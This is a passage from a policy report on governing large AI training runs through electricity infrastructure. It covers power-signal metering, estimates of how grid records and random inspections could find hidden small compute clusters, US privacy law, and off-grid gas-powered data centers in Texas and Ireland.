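A utility's meter comes closer, because the utility has no obvious reason to falsify readings for an AI company, although a very large customer might have some influence over it. Grid companies also need fast measurements to enforce their new limits on power swings. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the Southwest Power Pool plans to require recorders with higher resolution than standard phasor units. The limits weaken the training signal, but enforcing them will also give utilities better data on what remains of it.

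An AI regulator could start by asking for phasor data from the grid connections of sites whose operators claim to do only inference. It would need a legal right to the data, which a mandatory reporting law could provide, and staff who could run the tests. It would also have to protect these records even more carefully than annual figures, because they could reveal when a company started a large training run, how often the run stopped, and when it finished.

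The best place to measure is sometimes inside the site rather than at the grid connection. NASPI (2026), a federally supported group that promotes advanced grid instruments, published answers to questions from a March webinar. The presenters recommended monitoring a data center inside a microgrid, a small network with its own generation, at the point where the site connects to the grid. That suits a utility, which needs to know how the site affects its network. But on-site generators and batteries may absorb some of the swings in the chips' power use before they reach that point. An inspector who wanted to know what the chips were doing would need a meter on the cables that supply the computing halls, which would require permission to enter the site.

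## Finding undeclared AI clusters from grid records

Inspectors can only meter sites they know about. A company that wanted to train a large model in secret might spread its chips over many small sites instead of building a data center. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates how well the US government could find such sites from electricity records and random inspections.

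Chips training one model normally exchange results about once a second, so companies keep them in one building. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for several iterations before the sites exchange and average their changes. This reduces the data sent between sites so much that an ordinary internet connection can be fast enough.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop most large training runs. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will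 for such a treaty. Parshall set the size of the smallest hidden cluster at 16 H100s because that is the most a company could own under this draft without registering them.

### Why a small cluster uses as much power as 20 homes

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but the servers around the chips also use power, and so does the cooling.

| Step | Power for 16 chips |
| --- | --- |
| The chips alone, at their rated power | 11.2 kW |
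| Two complete eight-chip servers, at their rated power | 20.4 kW |
| The same servers at 80% of their rating, typical of training | About 16 kW |
| With 60% added for cooling | About 26 kW |

The cooling figure is the least certain. Parshall gives a range of 30 to 110%, which would put the total between 21 and 34 kilowatts. A total of 26 kilowatts works out to slightly more per chip than the 1.5 kilowatts assumed for large data centers in earlier examples.

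An average American household uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster uses as much power as 20 homes. The transformer on a pole that supplies a few houses can often carry only 25 to 50 kilowatts in total. The cluster would also need a second air conditioner running all year. Parshall therefore considers a hidden cluster in a home very unlikely and concentrates on businesses.

### Clusters with their own meter

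Many businesses use 26 kilowatts or more, but few use it steadily. Suppose a shop averages 26 kilowatts over a month and peaks at 52 on its busiest afternoon. Its load factor, the average divided by the peak, is 26 ÷ 52 = 0.5, which is typical of a business that closes at night. A cluster that trains around the clock has a load factor close to 1.

Of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, about 943,000 average more than 25 kilowatts. To estimate how many of these draw power as steadily as an AI cluster, Parshall looked at 796 metered buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts. Only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000, about 7,000 ordinary buildings would look like a cluster, which is few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The estimate is rough because most of the 796 buildings belong to universities and public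 bodies.

This test needs only a reading every 15 minutes or every hour, which about 85% of commercial meters already record. A company could make its demand look more ordinary by running the chips half the time, but it would then need twice as many clusters to finish on schedule.

### Comparing meters along a line

A cluster that steals its electricity has no meter recording its use. Utilities look for stolen power by energy balancing, which compares a meter upstream with the total of all the customers' meters downstream. Suppose a line leaving a substation delivers an average of 4,000 kilowatts. The customers' meters add up to 3,850, and engineers expect the wires and transformers to lose 120 as heat. The remaining 30 kilowatts must be going to unmetered users.

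In practice, engineers do not know the losses that precisely. In a British test that Parshall cites, losses calculated from half-hourly readings were off by roughly 0.4 to 1% of the power supplied. On the line in the example, that is 16 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as the cluster uses.

Sudden changes in load are easier to detect, because a steady error in the estimated losses is the same before and after. Parshall tested this on the California Institute of Technology's campus network. After subtracting the metered buildings, the unexplained load typically varied by about 4 or 5 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt cluster switching on would stand out. But about once a day, something else on campus caused a jump nearly as large. The method would also miss a cluster that was already running when monitoring began. Nobody has tried it for this purpose on an ordinary utility line, which may serve more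 than a thousand customers whose meters report only once an hour.

Faster instruments on these lines might pick up the regular training signal described in the previous section, but false alarms would be a serious problem. The country has about 200,000 such lines, so one false alarm per line per day would mean about 6 million a month.

### Clusters inside a larger customer's load

Energy balancing cannot find a cluster that pays for its power. If the cluster sits inside a factory or a hospital, the host's meter records the cluster's use along with everything else, and the upstream and downstream readings agree. The host's bill may not reveal it either. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a cluster using less than a fifth of the host's load, so a host must average at least 128 kilowatts to hide one. About 235,000 US sites are large enough, and inspectors would have to visit some of them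 at random.

Parshall gives the company two years to finish the run because, under a treaty that slowed AI progress, a longer run would fall behind one that started later with better chips and methods. In two years, 131 clusters could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

If inspectors visit a share x of the hosts, each cluster escapes with probability 1 − x, and all 131 escape with probability (1 − x)¹³¹. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that probability must fall to 5%:

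x = 1 − 0.05^(1/131) = 0.0226, or about 2.3%

0.0226 × 235,000 = about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year for two years

That is less than a tenth of the roughly 30,000 inspections the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) conducts each year.

A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 clusters, and the same formula gives

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206, or about 21%

0.206 × 235,000 = about 48,000 visits, or 24,000 a year

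The smaller run is harder to find because only one host in 18,000 has a cluster, compared with one in 1,800 for the larger run. Inspectors therefore need about ten times as many visits to find one.

The company gains almost nothing by hurrying. If it used 262 clusters to finish 10²⁶ operations in one year, inspectors would have half the time but twice as many targets, so they would need about 2,670 visits that year, almost the same annual rate as before.

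Someone hiding chips in larger clusters needs fewer sites, but also has fewer to choose from. Only about 700 US sites could conceal a cluster of 2,048 chips. Parshall's estimates, rounded here, cover three cluster sizes and assume that inspectors know which size to look for.

| Size of the run | 16-chip clusters | 128-chip clusters | 2,048-chip clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 clusters; 24,100 visits a year | 2 clusters; 8,200 visits | 1 cluster; 330 visits |
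| 10²⁶ operations | 131 clusters; 2,650 visits | 18 clusters; 1,630 visits | 1 cluster; 330 visits |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 clusters; 270 visits | 174 clusters; 180 visits | 12 clusters; 80 visits |

If the inspectors did not know the size, they would need about 40,000 visits a year for the smallest run, 6,700 for the middle one and 800 for the largest.

The method works best against the largest runs, which are also the most worrying, but poorly near the treaty's limit. A run just above 10²⁴ operations needs only two 16-chip clusters, so inspectors would have to visit 78% of all hosts, or about 91,000 a year, for the same 95% chance. This weakness would matter more as training methods improved, because 10²⁴ operations would then produce a more capable model.

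A determined organization could make even 91,000 visits a year. The Spanish utility Endesa carried out about 428,000 fraud inspections in 2024 and found theft in about one in six. But checking an electricity meter is much quicker than searching a factory for computers, so the treaty's inspectors would have a harder job than this comparison suggests.

### How the estimate changes under less favorable assumptions

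The figures above hold only if every visit to the right building finds the cluster, but an inspector could easily mistake AI servers for ordinary ones. If only half of those visits succeeded, the figures would double, to 5,300 a year for the run of 10²⁶ operations and 48,000 for the run of 10²⁵.

Parshall also assumes that the grid data would expose any cluster in a building too small to be one of the 235,000 hosts. In a trial on real meter records, a simple test for a lasting rise in a customer's monthly use missed 17 to 26% of simulated clusters. There are so many smaller buildings that these misses would roughly double the number of places to search. With both problems together, inspectors would need about 10,000 visits a year for the larger run and more than 90,000 for the smaller. Better analysis would probably miss fewer clusters, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

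More efficient chips would also make clusters harder to find. With newer Nvidia chips, a cluster equivalent to 16 H100s would draw 15 to 18 kilowatts instead of 26. That is still far too much for a typical home, but smaller businesses could hide one. A treaty could compensate by lowering the threshold as chips improved, but more ordinary users would then have to register.

A more basic limitation is that the utilities must cooperate and supply honest data. Parshall restricts the conclusion to a country where the inspectors can trust the measurements. Trusting them is reasonable if the US government is looking for a private company's clusters, but much less so under a treaty between the United States and China, where each government would want to know whether the other was hiding clusters and either could order its utilities to alter the records. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate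 their own power.

With 2,650 visits a year, inspectors should find about three of the 131 clusters in two years, and the other 128 could continue the training run. To stop it, the inspectors would have to trace the rest through purchase records, network connections or the people involved.

A good chance of discovery may still deter a company from trying. Parshall uses a standard formula from the theory of inspections, in which a rational company breaks the rule only if its chance of being caught is below

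gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Inspections with a 95% chance of detection deter any company whose expected gain is less than 19 times the penalty. A company that expected a secret model to be worth far more than that would still try to build one. Raising the chance of detection to 99% would take about 4,060 visits a year for the 131 clusters, instead of 2,650.

### How many clusters a hidden run would need

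In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) had concluded that a government could not detect clusters this small from their heat or electricity use. Parshall's results support that conclusion for clusters inside a large host, but not for clusters on their own meter.

The two also disagree about how many clusters a large run needs, even though Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator.

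| Size of the run | Rahman, 100-megabit connections | Rahman, 1-gigabit connections | Parshall, 1-gigabit connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ operations | 34 clusters, $31 million | 16 clusters, $13 million | 13 to 15 clusters |
| 10²⁶ operations | 4,706 clusters, $3.8 billion | No estimate | 124 to 298 clusters |

In Rahman's model, efficiency falls sharply as the number of copies grows, because copies that learn from different data diverge and their average is worse than any one of them should be. Rahman calculates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a single data center. Parshall assumes faster connections and reduces the penalty for combining many copies.

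The number of clusters a run needs affects both the cost of evasion and the chance of detection. At Rahman's price of about $800,000 per cluster, 131 clusters would cost about $106 million, which many companies could afford. Buying 4,706 clusters would cost about $3.8 billion, a purchase few companies could hide, and about 75 random visits a year would be enough to find one of the clusters. Both estimates are extrapolations, because the largest published run with these training methods used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

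Rahman recommends that the treaty also limit the total memory of unregistered chips to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site has to hold a whole copy of the model, so less memory means a smaller model or more sites. Parshall treats this limit as already part of the treaty. In Parshall's calculations, the limit makes little difference to a run of 10²⁵ operations, which would need 15 clusters instead of 13. A run of 10²⁶ would need 298 instead of 131, and the number of inspections would fall to about 1,170 a year.

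Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help, because each site might send less data than an average American home connection can carry. Rahman also favors a register of chips that can verify their location, short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers seem especially promising here. Parshall estimates that each cluster would need a repair visit about once a year, so 131 clusters would keep one or two technicians busy full time. Electricians and staff at the host sites might also notice unusual equipment, and any of these workers could report it.

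### How British Columbia found stolen power

Utilities have already found hidden loads of about this size. The best example is BC Hydro's search for electricity stolen by illegal cannabis growers. BC Hydro estimated it was losing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year before it installed smart meters. Parshall calculates that that much electricity would have powered the lights at 3,000 to 4,800 sites, each drawing 20 to 32 kilowatts. An opposition politician accused the utility of inventing its estimates to justify the meters, which BC Hydro denied.

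BC Hydro had installed 1.93 million smart meters by the end of 2015, according to its *Smart Metering program*. It could compare their readings with those from 9,116 measurement points on its network, about six for each local line. It expected electricity theft to fall to 175 gigawatt-hours or less that year, a cut of more than 80% rather than the planned 75%.

Energy balancing probably explains only part of the drop in theft. BC Hydro began using it across whole lines in 2015, but theft had been falling since 2012, so the customer meters and an earlier analysis of transformers must account for much of the decline.

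Closer monitoring can also change how people hide their electricity use. From 2006, British Columbia law let local governments obtain lists of homes with high electricity use to find cannabis growers. BC Hydro says electricity theft then increased dramatically. Growers who had paid for their power presumably began to bypass the meter to stay off the lists. An AI company might likewise respond to checks on commercial meters by moving its clusters inside larger host facilities.

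BC Hydro had a financial reason to look for thieves but less reason to pursue growers who paid. The Tyee (2018) reported that the utility knew of suspected growers using about $50 million worth of electricity a year and did not volunteer their names to the police. It did report confirmed theft and answer police requests about thousands of customers. A utility would likewise have no reason to report a hidden AI cluster that paid its bills unless a law required it to.

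Power records have been less effective for enforcing a national ban. When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, it ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. That September, 22% of the world's bitcoin computing was still in China, according to mining-network data cited by Parshall.

### Sacramento's lists of high-use homes

In California, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) went further than BC Hydro and gave police lists of customers who used a lot of electricity, which police wanted in order to find cannabis growers. According to court filings that Parshall cites, the threshold fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The lower threshold equals an average draw of 3.8 kilowatts, about as much as three typical homes. A large family or an electric car can also raise a household's use.

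The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented residents in a lawsuit against the utility, says there were more than 33,000 tips. One of the residents, Alfonso Nguyen, says on EFF's page about the case that police came twice to the home he shares with his elderly mother and demanded to search it.

In late 2025 a state court ruled that the program broke a California law restricting disclosure of customers' electricity data. The law has an exception for ongoing investigations, but the court held that searching the records of whole neighborhoods without "evidence to support a suspicion" did not qualify. The court dismissed a separate claim that the program violated the state constitution's search and seizure clause. EFF disagrees with that part of the decision.

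A 16-chip cluster would use about 19,000 kilowatt-hours a month, nearly seven times Sacramento's final threshold, so a search for clusters in homes would flag far fewer innocent people. But it would still mean searching everyone's records without suspecting anyone in particular, which is what the court objected to.

### What US privacy law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches and protects homes most strongly. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house to detect lamps used to grow cannabis. Courts have protected electricity records less. In 2012, a federal appeals court let drug investigators obtain an Alaska utility's records on three homes with a subpoena instead of a warrant.

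Detailed smart-meter data may get more protection than a traditional utility bill. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), another appeals court held that a city utility conducted a search by reading household meters every 15 minutes, because the data can reveal what people do at home. The court allowed the practice because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone, but said it might decide differently if police had easy access to the readings. A program that screened every home for illegal AI clusters could therefore fail in court. It would also find little if Parshall is right that such clusters are impractical in homes.

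Businesses have less protection. Parshall notes that inspectors can use administrative warrants, which are easier to obtain than criminal warrants. In the main precedent, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that OSHA inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, but do not have to show that the business has probably broken the law. They can instead show that they chose it under a neutral enforcement plan. A random sample of the 235,000 possible hosts would fit that rule well.

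Some industries, such as gun dealing and mining, are so closely regulated that inspectors can enter their premises without a warrant. Congress might be able to add companies that own large numbers of AI chips to that category. It would have more trouble justifying the same treatment for a hospital or a food factory just because the building uses enough electricity to hide a cluster.

The government would also need a right to the meter data. The Fourth Amendment does not stop a private utility from handing over records voluntarily, but state laws may. A federal law could require utilities to send commercial load data to an AI inspectorate and override conflicting state rules. To avoid a repeat of the Sacramento case, the law could exclude homes and forbid the inspectorate from passing the data to police investigating other crimes.

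## Going off-grid: which powers are lost and which remain

Until recently, only small sites such as bitcoin mines at oil wells ran without any connection to the grid. Now some of the largest AI companies plan to run data centers this way. Since the start of 2025, developers have announced nearly 60 projects to power data centers with behind-the-meter gas plants, according to *Scoop*, an article by Michael Thomas (2026) for the research firm Cleanview. Their combined capacity is 90 gigawatts, more than ERCOT's record demand. Developers will not build all of them, and some sites will also have a grid connection.

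### Amazon's campus at GW Ranch

GW Ranch is a site of more than 8,000 acres in Pecos County, West Texas, where the developer Pacifico Energy planned a gas plant with 35 turbines. The plant was rated at up to 7.65 gigawatts and expected to deliver about 5. In August 2026 Amazon confirmed it had acquired the site for an AI campus and would buy power from the plant. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 5 gigawatts would run about 3.3 million chips. A 100-day training run on all of them would take about 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the threshold in California's SB 53.

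The campus will have no utility to supply backup power, so it has to rely on spare turbines, batteries and more than one source of fuel. Pacifico plans up to 750 megawatts of solar panels and 1.8 gigawatts of batteries. Several pipelines will supply the gas, including a dedicated one from the Waha hub, a major trading point for West Texas gas, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Approves 7.65 GW Air Permit for Pacifico Energy’s AI Power Campus* (2026).

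The batteries would also protect the turbines from rapid swings in the computers' power demand. If one training run used the whole campus, demand could swing by 30%, or 1.5 gigawatts, about once a second. On the public grid, thousands of other generators and customers absorb part of such a swing. At GW Ranch, the campus's own equipment would have to absorb all of it, so Amazon has even more reason than a grid customer to smooth out the regular swings that an inspector would look for.

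Amazon wants the power quickly. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that demand for computing exceeded what its data centers could supply. Amazon also says the plant would avoid raising electricity costs for Texas families. In January, Pacifico promised customers power in the first half of 2027, with availability above 99.99%, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Satellite images from July show workers clearing the land.

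Amazon filed state construction permits for three data center buildings in the first week of August, when ERCOT stopped approving large loads because of the governor's audit. The pause couldn't stop this work, because a campus that starts on its own power doesn't need ERCOT's permission to switch on. According to the American Public Power Association, facilities with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's interconnection process, although they may still have to register with the state's utility commission.

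### A bridge to the grid or a permanent exit

GW Ranch may not stay off the grid. The state's public notice about its air permit, TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, says the plant "will not be connected or capable of selling electricity" to the local grid. But Amazon told Thomas that the campus was "designed to transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow." The notice states that its contents may change and are not enforceable, so Amazon has not broken a promise, but anyone who relied on the permit documents would misunderstand the company's plans.

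Microsoft has similar plans for a campus of about 2 gigawatts near Pecos, 30 miles to the west. A gas plant will supply it off-grid at first, and Microsoft expects to connect both the plant and the data center to the grid "over time", according to its *Powering the next wave of AI*. Starting in 2028, Chevron will sell Microsoft the power under a 20-year deal, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft turns to Chevron’s gas to power a Texas data centre*.

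A campus near Midland is more clearly using its own power as a bridge to a grid connection. Its owners plan to start in late 2027 with up to 486 megawatts of gas generators and may add a grid connection of up to 800 megawatts as early as 2029, according to Focal News' *Vistra, Diamondback and KKR's Helix Plan $2.3B Gas-Fired AI Data Center Campus* (2026). The grid could then supply most of the site's power, with the generators as backup. Amazon would find it much harder to rely on the grid at GW Ranch, since 5 gigawatts is about 6% of ERCOT's record demand.

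Using on-site generation as a bridge to the grid only postpones ERCOT's power to refuse or delay a connection. When the owner applies, ERCOT can study the site, ask who uses it and make the owner wait. But by then developers may have trained several generations of models there, and the owner can tolerate a delay because the computers are already running.

The power to cut off a campus's electricity may never return, even after the campus joins the grid. A campus that has run on its own turbines for three years can go back to them whenever ERCOT disconnects it. Texas's co-location rules might not help either, because they exempt plants first registered with a co-located load, which could include a plant built for one data center.

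### Laws that make leaving easier

A company that owns its generators and uses all the power itself is usually not a utility under state law. Selling power to another company is legally harder, because many states give the local utility a monopoly on retail sales. Amazon and Microsoft each plan to buy power this way, from a plant next to the data center. New Hampshire and Utah removed the legal obstacle to such sales in 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas proposed a federal exemption in January 2026.

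| | New Hampshire | Utah | Cotton's DATA Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since August 2025 | In force since May 2025 | In committee in both chambers in May 2026; later progress unconfirmed |
| Minimum size | None | 100 MW of combined customer demand | None |
| Registration | None in the law | Supplier must register with the state commission | None with NERC |
| Effect of a grid connection | Exemption ends, even if the connection is only for backup | Allowed with approvals and a contract | Exemption ends, even if the connection is only for backup |

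Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Off-Grid Electricity Provider* (2025), a supplier also loses its exemption if its system crosses a public road, so a large campus would need a single block of land. The supplier remains subject to the state's siting law for energy facilities, which covers power plants of 30 megawatts or more, so the state would have to approve a plant big enough for a major AI site.

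Utah keeps more control. Latitude Media's *Utah is taking a different approach to new data center load* explains that state law lets large customers buy from the utility, buy from another supplier over the utility's lines, or use a closed system with no grid connection. The Utah Legislature's *Electric Utility Amendments* (2025) requires the supplier in a closed system to describe its generators and give the commission copies of its permits. The law applies only to contracts for service that begins by the end of 2034.

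The commission can suspend or revoke a supplier's registration. The supplier must then stop serving the data center once the customer has had a reasonable chance to find another source. This is a slow way to cut power, but it works on a site the grid operator can't disconnect. The main grounds for suspension or revocation are failures to meet the law's requirements, such as having enough generation. The same law exempts closed systems from oversight as public utilities, so a supplier would challenge a suspension based on what its customer was computing.

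West Virginia's 2025 law lets the state certify microgrid districts, where a private plant can supply data centers outside ordinary rate regulation. It also prevents counties and cities from applying their own zoning and noise rules, so they lose a power to refuse a site. According to *How a law to allow microgrids made way for a massive data* (Guzmán, 2026), critics called a last-minute amendment to a New Mexico microgrid law an "end run around public regulation" for the Project Jupiter data center.

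Cotton's bill, the *DATA Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would exempt some suppliers from the Federal Power Act, including its reliability standards. It would cover only suppliers set up after it became law, and only for new customers that no retail supplier had served before, so an existing data center could not leave its utility and claim the exemption. The exemption would change less than it seems to, because FERC and NERC already have little authority over a plant with no grid connection.

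Two other effects of the bill could matter more. The energy secretary's emergency orders also rest on the Federal Power Act, so under the bill the secretary could no longer use them to call on an off-grid plant in a winter storm. The bill would also exempt suppliers from other federal requirements on matters under the secretary's jurisdiction. Because the EIA is part of the Department of Energy, a supplier could argue that the exemption covers EIA surveys. Congress would have to rule out that reading if it wanted to make data centers report their electricity use.

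The bill would leave state law in place. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that utilities would probably oppose the bill because it threatened their revenue, and that any arrangement between utilities and the new suppliers would need approval in each state.

### What the grid authorities lose

The table compares the three powers over different kinds of site.

| Power | Supplied by the grid | Co-located, with a grid connection | Off-grid |
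| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate | Kept | Kept: the grid connection still needs approval | Lost, apart from any duty to register |
| Meter | Kept | Weakened: the grid meter misses power that comes directly from the plant | Lost |
| Switch | Kept, though backup generators can outlast a short cut | Weakened: the data center may keep running on the plant's power | Lost, apart from slow remedies such as Utah's |

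Going off-grid also removes the usual reason for these powers, which is protecting the grid. Utility Dive reported that in July 2026, a fault on one line in northern Virginia led about 3,800 megawatts of data center load to drop off the grid, the largest such event in PJM's history. PJM responded by considering rules to keep data centers connected. A campus with no grid connection can't cause such an event, so an engineer worried about the grid has no reason to object when a campus leaves.

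Some outside checks remain. A large gas plant needs fuel from a pipeline company, which meters the gas and can shut it off. The plant also needs an air permit, which identifies the site and limits its emissions. Its owner may have to report to state agencies, although the EIA's main surveys of power plants have long excluded plants with no grid connection. Satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, according to Parshall.

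Gas meter records could replace some of the lost electricity data. If GW Ranch's turbines burn 9 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas for each megawatt-hour, delivering 5 gigawatts will take about a billion cubic feet a day. An inspector could use that burn rate and the pipeline's records to estimate the site's average power use. But the records could not show the one-second power cycles of a training run, and no law lets the pipeline company cut off gas because of what its customer is computing.

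Emissions reports support a similar estimate. GW Ranch is allowed to emit 33.2 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, which corresponds to an average output of about 7.2 gigawatts on the same fuel assumption. That is well above the planned 5 gigawatts, so the limit would hardly restrict the amount of computing.

### Air permits as a substitute gate

Air permitting is the strongest remaining power over a new gas-powered campus, because it can delay the project before anyone trains a model there. Pennsylvania has begun to use environmental permits this way. In August 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro ordered the state's environmental department to favor data centers above 25 megawatts whose developers sign an agreement to follow state standards on power supply and costs, Utility Dive reported. The department reviews these developers' applications as they come in, while other developers must first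 obtain every local permit and any water approvals they need.

A state could also use such an agreement to get a developer's promise to report large training runs. The developer would trade information for speed, as in the federal proposal discussed earlier, but the trade wouldn't depend on the grid. Legal authority would be the difficulty, because an environmental department has little more reason than a utility to ask about AI safety. Shapiro's order also favors sites that pay for the right kind of power, a condition much closer to the department's usual work.

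Texas approves very large plants readily. In February 2026 its environmental commissioners gave final approval to a site outside Amarillo with 90 gas turbines, and a month later the developer applied for another 5 gigawatts, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede from the power*. A company might also run turbines before it has a permit. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center for about a year before the county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

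Permit filings can reveal a project to the public, as Amazon's did at GW Ranch, but regulators sometimes let developers withhold details. In 2025 the developer of a gas plant in Tucker County, West Virginia, redacted much of its air permit application as confidential business information, and the state accepted the redactions. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, Shapiro's order bars state agencies from signing confidentiality agreements with data center developers.

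Local governments may also have a say. At least 81 US cities and counties have moratoria on data centers, according to a National League of Cities database cited by Utility Dive. But Texas counties have very little zoning power. *Developer behind Amazon's Pecos County data center approaches Brewster County officials* (Cantrell, 2026) reports that Pacifico met Brewster County officials in September about a project similar to GW Ranch. The county's main leverage was probably over tax breaks.

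### Ireland's answer to on-site gas

Ireland faced the same problem several years earlier. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and most of them are around Dublin, where the grid is short of capacity. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to favor data centers outside constrained areas and those that could generate their own power or reduce demand on request. The national grid operator, EirGrid, indicated that new sites around Dublin would probably have to wait until 2028.

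Several developers asked Gas Networks Ireland, the state-owned pipeline company, for enough gas to run their sites without the electricity grid. In July 2022 the government stated that off-grid data centers powered mainly by fossil fuels on site would not be in line with national policy, arguing that they would increase emissions and do nothing to make better use of the grid. The statement wasn't a legal ban, but planning authorities could take it into account, and the state owned the company that would have to supply the gas. No Texas official has comparable power over GW Ranch.

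In December 2025 the regulator set out a way for data centers to return to the grid. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the grid capacity it requests and takes part in the wholesale electricity market. After a transition period, the operator must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand from new renewable generation in Ireland. It must report every year on its renewable energy and emissions.

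Ireland has made on-site generation a condition of joining the grid, while US developers often use it to avoid waiting for a connection. EirGrid, the Irish grid operator, can still refuse a site. It also learns a good deal about the on-site power plant, because generators in the wholesale market have to tell the grid operator what they can produce.

The policy does less to support the power to cut off a data center. If on-site generators can meet the data center's full demand, its owner could keep the computers running after EirGrid disconnected it from the grid. That helps a grid operator that needs to reduce demand on the grid during a shortage, but it would make it harder for a government to stop a training run at any such site.

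### What independence costs

An off-grid campus needs spare generators because it can't draw backup power from outside. Suppose a 300-megawatt campus uses 50-megawatt turbines that each work 95% of the time and fail independently. The last column also assumes the operator can slow the chips when power is short.

| Turbines | Total capacity | Time short of full power each year | Computing lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
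| 6 | 300 MW | 2,321 hours | 5% |
| 7 | 350 MW | 389 hours | 0.8% |
| 8 | 400 MW | 51 hours | 0.1% |
| 9 | 450 MW | 6 hours | 0.01% |
| 10 | 500 MW | 33 minutes | 0.001% |

Pacifico advertises availability above 99.99%, which allows less than 53 minutes a year without full power. This campus would need ten turbines to achieve that, two-thirds more capacity than it uses. A larger plant needs proportionally fewer spares because each spare can back up more turbines. GW Ranch's turbines have a combined rating about 53% above the planned output, and Microsoft's plant will have about a third more capacity than its campus needs. Part of this extra capacity presumably makes up for the output that turbines lose in hot weather.

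A company that only trains models can manage with fewer turbines. At the value of computing used earlier, the campus produces about $3.5 billion of computing a year. The eighth turbine prevents the loss of about $25 million of that each year, so if it costs $100 million ($2,000 per kilowatt), it pays for itself in four years. The ninth would take about 30 years. A training company might stop at eight, while a cloud provider that promises its customers continuous service would buy more.

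The eight turbines would cost $800 million, as much as 83 days of computing at the campus. The true cost may be higher, since people familiar with Chevron's project put its first phase at roughly $7 billion, according to the Miami Herald. Even if that sum paid for all 2.67 gigawatts, it would be more than $2,600 per kilowatt. At that price, the eight turbines would cost a little over $1 billion, or 109 days of computing.

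Off-grid power need not cost more than grid power. If gas costs $3 per million BTU, fuel comes to $27 per megawatt-hour. Spreading $800 million over 20 years at 8% interest adds about $31, and maintenance perhaps $5, for a total of $63. At the illustrative prices in the Ohio example, a grid customer of the same size would pay about $64. The comparison is unusually favorable to off-grid power in West Texas, because oil producers there often have more gas than the pipelines can carry away. But even if off-grid power cost twice as much, the extra expense would be about 5% of the value of the computing.

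The reliability figures are more doubtful, because turbines don't always fail independently. A frozen gas field or a broken pipeline could stop them all at once. During the February 2021 storm, freezing equipment cut gas production across Texas when power plants needed it most. Several pipelines into GW Ranch would protect against a break in one, but not against a freeze across the gas field. In such a freeze, a campus with no grid connection would have only its batteries, solar panels and any fuel it had stored.

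Developers also have to queue for turbines. Brian Boland, chief financial officer of Joulent, which is developing the Microsoft plant with Chevron, told Argus that buying turbines and high-voltage equipment early had been "critical" to winning the deal. Even so, the plant's first power is due in 2028, the same year Texas's Batch Zero allocations begin. A developer who ordered turbines today could easily wait longer than one already in the grid queue.

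### How the threat of leaving weakens regulators

A company can benefit from the option to leave the grid without using it. Wisconsin's We Energies asked regulators to relax credit rules for data centers because it feared losing investment, and a credible plan for an off-grid campus raises the same fear. The utility would lose the customer's payments, and the state might lose tax revenue if the company also moved elsewhere. Texas alone has so many custom-built power plants under way that The Texas Tribune calls them a "shadow grid".

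The strength of the threat depends mostly on whether the wait is shorter for a grid connection or for turbines. Suppose a company could connect to the grid in one year but would have to wait two for turbines. Going off-grid would delay its campus by a year and cost it about $3.5 billion of computing, so it would probably accept a reporting rule that cost a few million dollars. If the grid connection took four years, the company would order the turbines anyway, and the regulator would have nothing to offer until the company wanted to connect.

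The threat to go off-grid is much weaker once a customer is connected. A data center under Ohio's tariff owes minimum charges for years even if it stops using power. It would also need land for a power plant next to a building that may be in a crowded suburb, and a pipeline big enough to supply the plant. Regulators can therefore press existing customers harder than new ones, although they risk discouraging the next developer.

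For AI oversight, it also matters which companies would leave the grid. A grid reliability rule still works well enough if a few sites go off-grid, because those sites no longer burden the grid. But if a state required only grid customers to report their training runs, the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave. Even if only 5% left, the rule could fail in its purpose if one of them ran the project inspectors most needed to see.

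That risk is smaller for the very largest sites, because a company can't build a multi-gigawatt gas plant in secret. The state would know which campus fell outside the reporting rule, but it would still need a law that applied there.

### Small, remote and offshore sites

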